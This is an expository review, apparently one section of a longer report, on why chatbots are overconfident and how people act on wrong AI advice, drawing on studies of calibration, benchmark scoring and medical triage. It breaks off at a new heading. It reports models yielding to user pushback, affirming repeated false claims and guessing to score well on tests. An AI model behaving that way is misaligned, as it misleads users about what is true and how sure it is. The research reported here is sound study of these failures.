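A user who doubts an answer may ask the chatbot how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that chatbots tend to give too high a figure when asked this. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message, with otherwise identical wording.

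Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own than when it seemed to come from the user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale of phrases. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences were 11 and 22 points. The researchers tested all four options for each question this way. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the models' own, and between 135% and 243% when they seemed to come from the user.

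Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias* and suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence estimate. This reduced calibration error on most of their tests. But three out of four proposed answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence for every answer would have helped. They found that the extra confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right, which suggests that the method mainly corrects the overall level of confidence.

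In this experiment, the answer stays the same and only its apparent author changes, so that change must cause the higher confidence. At least some of a chatbot's growing certainty can therefore come from its own earlier text, without help from the user. The chat logs of delusional episodes could not show whether a chatbot's earlier endorsements caused its later ones.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

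The best-known explanation for confident errors is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it scores higher on average if it always guesses. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint of the paper, reviewed ten influential tests, and Kalai and colleagues report that the vast majority of popular tests grade this way.

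Their theory also explains why models make these errors in the first place. A model first learns to predict text, which works well for regular patterns such as spelling but poorly for isolated facts. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the model's error rate on such facts at this stage is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model states will be wrong. Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but scoring that penalizes a model for not answering works against this.

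The remedy they propose is to state a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, guessing pays only when

probability of being right > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions, varying the penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

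*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding models for answering "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This is stronger evidence that rewards affect overconfidence than the scoring argument alone, which shows that guessing raises a model's score but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from rewarding guesses.

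Researchers disagree about how far errors would fall if models were scored better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that scoring only amplifies a baseline of errors that no model can avoid. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of work done mostly by the company's own researchers, says invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be true, because a model that may decline to answer can avoid stating falsehoods but will leave some questions unanswered.

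A more practical objection is that abstention may have little to do with the chance of being wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts that stated the confidence required to answer. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models would have answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly if forced to, so abstaining on nearly everything lost many right answers.

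Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they did not have to estimate it. They still barely took the threshold into account. Good calibration alone would therefore not be enough to make these models abstain sensibly. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes, so the failure may be partly due to model size.

The incentive account also doesn't easily explain how much models differ. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, with "NA" available as an answer. The models made up a classification between 0.5% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. Developers compete on much the same public tests, so those tests can't be the whole reason for the spread. The high scores call for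 some caution, because a model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored 100% on invented names.

### Training on human preference

The other common explanation is that people prefer confident answers and developers train models to please people. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that the reward models used in this training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. They also compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE.

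This training usually has two stages, imitation of good answers and then adjustment to preferences, so the comparison cannot show which stage causes the harm. Moon's models were available after each stage. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after the preference stage than before it. The models came from only four related training recipes, and Moon treats this comparison as observational.

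Preference training may do less harm than these figures suggest. Moon points to work from 2022 in which preference-trained models looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted one setting, the "temperature", which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. That adjustment could not have worked if training had destroyed the information about which answers were likely to be right. As with the conjectures, the problem seems to be more with the models' overall level of confidence than with how they rank their answers. Commercial models commonly go through preference training, yet the reasoning models in LifeEval came within a percentage point of the truth on average.

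Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to state better probabilities, using a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. They attribute this to the models' limited range of confidence before this training, which can only reinforce or discourage what a model already produces. The three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one answer in twenty, even when they were wrong. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. AUROC and ECE both improved when the researchers first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence.

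### When the user is wrong or objects

The questions so far have been neutral, but an under-qualified user often brings a mistaken belief to the conversation. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, as Financial Express described it, Rodriguez and colleagues gave models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them as many as 50 times in the same chat. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, rejected 96 of the 100 at first, but after 50 repetitions it had accepted 18. In 34 of 100 conversations, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again.

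This is direct evidence that a user can amplify a model's errors. Only the number of times the user repeated the claim changed, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain the shift. Four of the models also corrected all of their false affirmations when the researchers showed them the same text in a new conversation. These models evidently had the knowledge to reject the claims, but the original conversation kept them from using it.

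Across seven models, the rate of affirming false statements ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Newer models may do better, so these rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current chatbots. However, a claim about five-sided squares is an easy test. Models were more likely to affirm false claims about obscure subjects, and a belief about boiling green beans is both less familiar and more plausible than a five-sided square.

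Users can also push a model away from a right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, factual questions and then replied with messages meant to change its answers. After one such message, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three sets of questions. Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of that imbalance would be expected on questions the model mostly gets right, because it starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

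The model's confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where its confidence rose after the objection, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These figures measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own words, which users never see. But the pattern was similar when the researchers asked the model to state its confidence, and ECE on one set of trivia questions rose from 22% to 42%. Gemma 2 9B, another small model of the same age, was generally steadier, so chatbots differ in how readily they yield to pressure.

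This result may be compatible with ownership bias, even though a model that overrates its own answers might be expected to defend them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, but their user only asked for a confidence estimate, whereas the user in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues argued. If both results hold for the same chatbot, an under-qualified user who politely asks whether the beans are safe gets too much reassurance about a wrong answer, and one who objects because of a misconception may talk the chatbot out of a right one.

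Preference training is again the most likely source of sycophancy, since reward models sometimes score agreement above correction. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that sycophancy is most dangerous when researchers present an interpretation and ask for criticism, because the model tends to agree and so adds to their confirmation bias. Finding out how that agreement affects a person's judgment requires an experiment with people.

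### Answers without a number

Most of these tests depend on a prompt that requires the model to state a probability. In ConfidenceBench, the model had to return a letter for its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. The accountant didn't ask for a probability and got a time of 45 minutes and a list of steps. A model that would have stated 60% confidence if asked can write the same recipe as one that would have stated 99%.

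Verbal hedges do not solve this, because the reader has to decide what they mean. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and converted the phrases to equally spaced probabilities, so that "high" counted as 83%. A model that is right 83% of the time when it reports "high" confidence is perfectly calibrated on that scale, but a reader who takes "high" to mean 95% will still trust it too much. The study included no readers, so it did not measure how people interpret the phrases. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them, even though these replies most resemble what an ordinary user sees.

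Tests without users also can't detect the effect of a conversational format, because a model's calibration score would be the same in every format. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people rated accurate and partly inaccurate information that seemed to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. People found the information more credible when it came in conversational form.

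## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice

People don't always use an answer they find credible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured what people do with wrong AI answers. In five online experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw.

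The researchers wanted questions that the model would usually get wrong. If its advice were usually right, people would have a good reason to answer more often, so a drop in abstention would prove little. The researchers therefore asked about visual details that people rarely write about online, which a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent. Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of these questions wrong.

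In the first experiment, people without the AI abstained on 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it abstained on 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment replaced it with three recorded answers for each question. Anyone who asked saw one of the three at random. People abstained on 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

### More answers, fewer right ones

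In the third experiment (Study 2 in the paper), people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.6% of the questions right and reported an average confidence of 29.6, while people with the AI got 10.0% right and reported 75.9. If we read the scale as a percentage, which is only roughly fair because people weren't asked for a probability, confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 points without the AI and by 66 points with it.

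Wrong answers rose from 55% of the questions to 89%. Abstentions fell by 16 percentage points and right answers by 18, so the AI led to wrong answers even where people would have answered correctly without it. This is amplification by the definition used here, at least from system to user, because access to wrong answers made people's own errors more likely and more firmly held.

Some of the correct answers that people gave up may have been sensible guesses rather than knowledge, because the scoring key accepted "green" for the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and "a car" for the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy. One of the 18 recorded answers also counted as right, because it said that the turtle was green. Anyone who copied every recorded answer would therefore have scored 5.6% on average. Copying could account for more than half of the 10% that people with the AI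 got right, so the answers that really were wrong probably did a little more harm than reported.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in abstention cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants could not necessarily have known that. Three better-known models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often answered the same questions correctly, though all three got the vehicle question wrong. People used to such chatbots therefore had some reason to expect a correct answer. Relying on the tool may have been a reasonable policy applied to an unusually bad adviser, though this can still produce a joint failure.

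### What small stakes changed

In three of the experiments, the researchers told half of the participants that they would earn $0.10 for each right answer, lose $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gain nor lose by abstaining. In Studies 3 and 4, this rule also appeared beside every question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, so nobody could avoid seeing it.

| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
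|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI were more accurate in all three experiments when money was at stake, but most of the drop in abstention remained. In Studies 2 and 3, they also asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Asking less often cannot fully explain the better accuracy, because accuracy doubled in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. Some people must have read the wrong answer and rejected it.

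Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, the group without the AI was right on about 42% of the questions it answered, so even these people answered too often. On average, they would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions, while people with the AI would have lost about 38 cents, roughly their whole £0.30 base payment. Both groups would have lost nothing by abstaining every time. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested also answered too often when wrong answers carried a penalty.

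The confidence figures help explain why the penalty had so little effect. People with the AI reported a confidence of 73.5 when money was at stake, only slightly below the 75.9 they reported otherwise. Someone who really is 73% sure should answer under this rule. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to use it, but much of the result could come from people holding a false belief about the answer and acting sensibly on it.

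Before Studies 2 to 4, the researchers registered a prediction that higher stakes would increase abstention and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The data did not support this prediction in any of the three studies. Stakes had the clearest effect in Study 3, where they raised abstention by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 points with it, from 2% to 8%. The difference between the two increases has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the AI could have weakened the effect somewhat without the experiment detecting it. The AI did not cancel the effect, since the increase among people who had it was statistically clear.

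### Cognitive surrender

Film trivia gives people little to reason about, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that anyone could solve with some thought. The puzzles came from a test in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first.

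In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each answered seven puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could open a chat with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each time with a short, confident explanation. People who opened the chat followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers they didn't follow, was therefore about 20%.

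Those percentages cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, about half of the total. They also overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and then read "ten cents" counts as having followed the chatbot. The accuracy figures give a better measure, since chance decided whether a person had a chatbot and whether it was right:

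| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Assuming the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). This is strong evidence that the system influenced its users, but the effect is much smaller than a reader might infer from the 79.8% figure.

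People with the chatbot still did better overall. It was right about half the time, so their average accuracy works out at roughly 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. On these figures, a chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would raise average accuracy if people kept using it in the same way. People's confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and did not fall reliably among those who had received more wrong answers. As in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, an aid can improve the average result while causing errors that people would not have made without it.

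Shaw and Nave call this behavior *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over part of a task while continuing to think, and from automation bias, which they regard as narrower and concerned with particular errors. However, the experiments record people's answers rather than their thoughts, so a person who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully but missed the flaw would count as having surrendered. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

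The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% versus 75%), but they solved fewer puzzles whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. In the third experiment, some people received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

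That is a larger improvement than the ten-cent stakes produced for the film questions. The feedback may be the reason, although the experiment did not test it separately from the money. Incentives and feedback also made people better at puzzles in general. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle each person had to solve without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles with a wrong chatbot, so the gap between the two did not close. Outside a laboratory, feedback like this is often missing or late, as with the accountant's jars, which look fine for months.

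People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Both findings are correlations, and neither trait is the same as knowing the subject. Testing the effect of subject knowledge requires comparing novices with experts.

### Raising and lowering the stated confidence

In both sets of experiments, people accepted wrong answers that sounded sure, but the researchers never varied how sure the answers sounded. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice.

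The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average.

| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
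| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

The advice was equally accurate in each group, so the displayed confidence score must have caused the difference in adoption. Li and colleagues' measure of how often people accepted wrong advice was 28.2% with the matched scores and 41.3% with the inflated ones. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. They had practiced with the AI on ten photographs but hadn't learned which answers were correct.

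In a second experiment, another 126 people were told in advance whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and were given feedback during practice. This time, 74% recognized the overconfident AI, and they accepted wrong advice less often than the earlier group had (31.6% against 41.3%). But the warning did not identify which answers were wrong, and they also rejected more correct advice. Their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly better than the 7.2 points without the warning. They seem to have concluded that an overconfident AI is also bad at recognizing cities, which was not true of this one.

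### When exaggerated confidence helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reached an apparently opposite result in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants chose between two options in four tasks: dating a painting, recognizing a city, detecting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing someone's income level from census data. They marked their answer on a sliding scale from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

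In a first round of data, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a small model to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and by how much, and then looked for a way of displaying confidence that would give the best final answers. They used this rule, where A is the logarithm of the odds that the advice gives to the option it favors:

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αA + β))

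With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the advice's original confidence. Raising β increases every confidence score without changing which option the advice favors. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, 60% confidence appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The researchers fitted both numbers to their data, and the resulting display exaggerated the confidence of both right and wrong advice.

The researchers then randomly gave new participants either the honest or the exaggerated version of the AI's advice. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), the university's own account of the work, reports that exaggeration raised accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. In a further test on paintings and cities, British participants' accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 points.

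In both studies, people respond more to advice that looks more confident. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' model of their data, people were most likely to change their response when the advice was confident and wrong. Most people start with the right answer, so wrong advice is more likely to contradict them. The studies differ only on whether the extra influence helps, which depends on how good the advice is compared with the person receiving it.

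Suppose a person and an adviser disagree and one of them is right. Switching to the advice gains a right answer if the adviser is right and loses one if the person is. If their errors were independent, the ratio of useful switches to harmful ones would be:

[adviser's accuracy × (1 − person's accuracy)] ÷ [person's accuracy × (1 − adviser's accuracy)]

| Task | People alone | Advice | Useful switches per harmful switch |
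|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli) | 63.7% | 90.1% | 5.2 |
| Cities (Vodrahalli) | 70.7% | 87.5% | 2.9 |
| Census (Vodrahalli) | 70.1% | 78.1% | 1.5 |
| Sarcasm (Vodrahalli) | 72.7% | 78.1% | 1.3 |
| Cities (Li) | 65.1% | 70% | 1.3 |

People and advisers probably tend to fail on the same questions, which would make the true ratios higher. Even so, the table fits the results fairly well. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks. In their simulations, exaggeration added 3.1 percentage points to final accuracy when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and only 0.7 at 75%. A straight line through the last two figures reaches zero at about 73%, slightly above the accuracy of the AI in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The two experiments differ too much to put much weight on that number, but exaggeration clearly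 helped less when the advice was less accurate.

Li and colleagues' experiment had 1.3 useful switches for each harmful one. That ratio alone suggests exaggerated confidence should have had little effect, but it cut the accuracy gain from 11.9 points to 7.2. One possible reason is that the calibrated AI's confidence scores ranged from 55% to 85%, and the lowest ones served as a warning. The overconfident AI's scores never fell below 65%, so people may have lost a cue for when to keep their own answer.

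An AI that exaggerates its confidence can help only people who would otherwise give good advice too little weight. Participants in both studies had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people typically underuse advice in that situation. People answering the film questions did not have to commit first, and those with the AI almost entirely stopped declining to answer. The accountant also asked the AI before forming an answer, so a more confident tone could not have helped by correcting too much reliance on the accountant's own judgment.

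Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is not currently suitable for practical use and acknowledge that it can mislead people. They did not test whether people would learn to discount advice given with exaggerated confidence. None of their participants were experts, and the advice was generally better than the participants' own judgments.

### Confidence that nobody stated

Both experiments displayed confidence on a scale, which chatbots seldom do. Experiments on interface design could test whether words or other formats have the same effect. Without an explicit signal, a user has to infer how sure the system is. Psychologists Colombatto and Fleming studied how people infer confidence from the speed and ease of a response. These cues are useful with human advisers, who often hesitate when they are guessing, but a chatbot can produce an invented answer as quickly and smoothly as a true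 one.

The recorded film answers had no confidence scores but were detailed. One said the car in the Italian comedy was a 2007 Fiat 500, which suited the character's "practical and resourceful nature". The car was actually a Toyota. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They also list two rival explanations that their data cannot exclude. People may simply trust the AI, or having an answer available may make them feel they have less to lose by committing to a response. Showing people the same wrong answer, worded flatly for some and hesitantly for others, would help to separate these explanations.

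### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI systems can fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on ones that people find hard, an unevenness that researchers call the "jagged frontier". Watching where a system fails may therefore not protect people from its other errors. If they judge a chatbot as they would a person, an elementary mistake should lower their expectations for harder questions, but it does not reliably predict how well the chatbot will answer them.

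Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how an AI tool's errors affect people's willingness to rely on it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price paid that price rather than their bid, which gave participants a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

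Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were almost the same whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams ($0.23 against $0.25, not a statistically significant difference), although Anthis and colleagues had predicted that easy errors would discourage people more. Easy errors did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more than hard ones did.

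The bids also changed less than the tool's performance did. If the tool had kept failing at the rate people had just seen, each attempt would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. People may have bid low because they doubted their ability to describe the diagrams, but that would not easily explain why the errors changed their bids so little. The result suggests that people undervalue a reliable tool and adjust too little when it proves unreliable.

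This experiment measures whether people are willing to use a tool after seeing it fail, not whether they accept a particular wrong answer. Participants could easily spot a bad diagram by comparing it with the sketch it was supposed to match, and they also saw a summary of the errors. An under-qualified user usually has neither a reference to compare against nor a summary of errors. If the accountant had watched the chatbot give five wrong canning times out of ten, without knowing that they were wrong, he or she would have had no reason to trust it less.

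### From laboratory rates to ordinary use

These experiments can't show how often people act on wrong answers in daily life, partly because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong on nearly all of the film questions, about half of the puzzles and 30% of the city photographs. The acceptance rates may not carry over to daily life either. The 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers comes from puzzles with a tempting mistake built in, and may not hold for a chatbot that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether abstention falls as far when the advice is mostly correct. It could fall further, because people would have more reason to trust the advice.

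The stakes were also tiny. Ten cents and a question about a cartoon turtle give people little reason to check advice, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. People deciding about their health or savings may look for a second source, or may be worried enough to take the first clear answer. Money and feedback helped people handle wrong advice better in these experiments, which suggests that the experiments could overstate how often people follow wrong advice when they care about a decision and soon see its results. This applies less to decisions whose results take months or years to appear.

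The experiments could understate the problem because, as in Skitka's flight simulator, nothing participants believed or typed could make the advice worse. Even those who could chat freely with GPT-4o received an answer to each puzzle that had been randomly chosen in advance. The experiments also supplied the puzzles and film questions, whereas people with problems of their own have to work out what to ask and which facts to mention.

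## Experiments in which non-experts work through a problem with a chatbot

When people describe a problem to a chatbot in their own words, what they leave out or get wrong can change the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read medical scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a very bad headache during an evening at the cinema. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition that had influenced their choice.

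Three groups could talk to a chatbot for as long as they liked. The chatbot ran on one of three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used what they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group made 600 attempts at scenarios from a set of ten. For each scenario, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering. Participants identified a condition correctly if they named at least one on that list. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as a student's degree subject, so participants had to work out which facts to pass on.

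### Where the right answers went

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no person involved.

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

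On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, and in about 69% when they had only what users told them. Users then gave an answer with no relevant condition in roughly half or more of the conversations that had mentioned one.

Blind acceptance can't explain this. The scoring didn't penalize wrong conditions, so copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have made users right about 69% of the time, twice as often as they actually were. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

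People who can't tell which of two suggested conditions fits their symptoms are prone to relying on the chatbot both too little and too much, and trusting it more or less would not help them choose between the conditions. The results also fit interviews in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where people tended to use such tools to gather and analyze information but put it together and made the final decision themselves.

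The control group was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did. Bean and colleagues didn't test why. One possible reason is that a web page about gallstones lists all the usual symptoms, including ones the reader hadn't thought to mention, whereas a chatbot responds to the symptoms the user reports.

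The models were less good at choosing a course of action. Given the full scenario, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants chose correctly in 43.0%, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne, a family doctor, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous because it may not recognize when someone needs urgent help. The experiment did produce such failures, but chatbot users and the control group, who mostly searched the web, did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care.

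In the study by Bean and colleagues, users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident on average as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, by contrast, access to AI more than doubled people's confidence. The results may differ because Bean and colleagues' control group could look things up online.

### What users left out

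Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario wrote about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. People who don't know that the location matters have little reason to mention it, so the lack of knowledge that stops them from checking the answer also makes their question worse.

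Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. Some of the chatbots' errors had little to do with the user's description. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, the chatbot began with a correct answer and added incorrect ones after the user supplied more details.

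Users didn't always accept such errors. One person, whose scenario described the pain of a kidney stone, steered Llama 3 to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms. Another seems to have held back information on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions. But one user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, describes two users who got opposite advice from GPT-4o for the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One user reported "a terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other user described the same symptoms but added that the headache was the worst ever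 and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room.

Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar, and Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the difference between these messages was medically important. A severe headache that starts suddenly is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the first user, who didn't mention the sudden start, had left out perhaps the most important fact in the scenario. GPT-4o's reply was still bad. It included no question about how the headache had started, and a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, which came up in the reply to the other user. If the first user had followed the advice, both the user and GPT-4o would have contributed to the failure.

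This pair of conversations can't prove that the missing word caused the bad advice. Chatbots' replies are usually partly random, so the same message might have produced a better reply on another try. Sending each message to GPT-4o a hundred times would show how much the wording mattered.

The Star also reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to result from user error. The paper's finding is narrower than that, since it counted 16 incomplete first messages out of 30. Some of those conversations may have gone wrong for other reasons, and some may have ended well.

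### How much of the loss comes from the user's words

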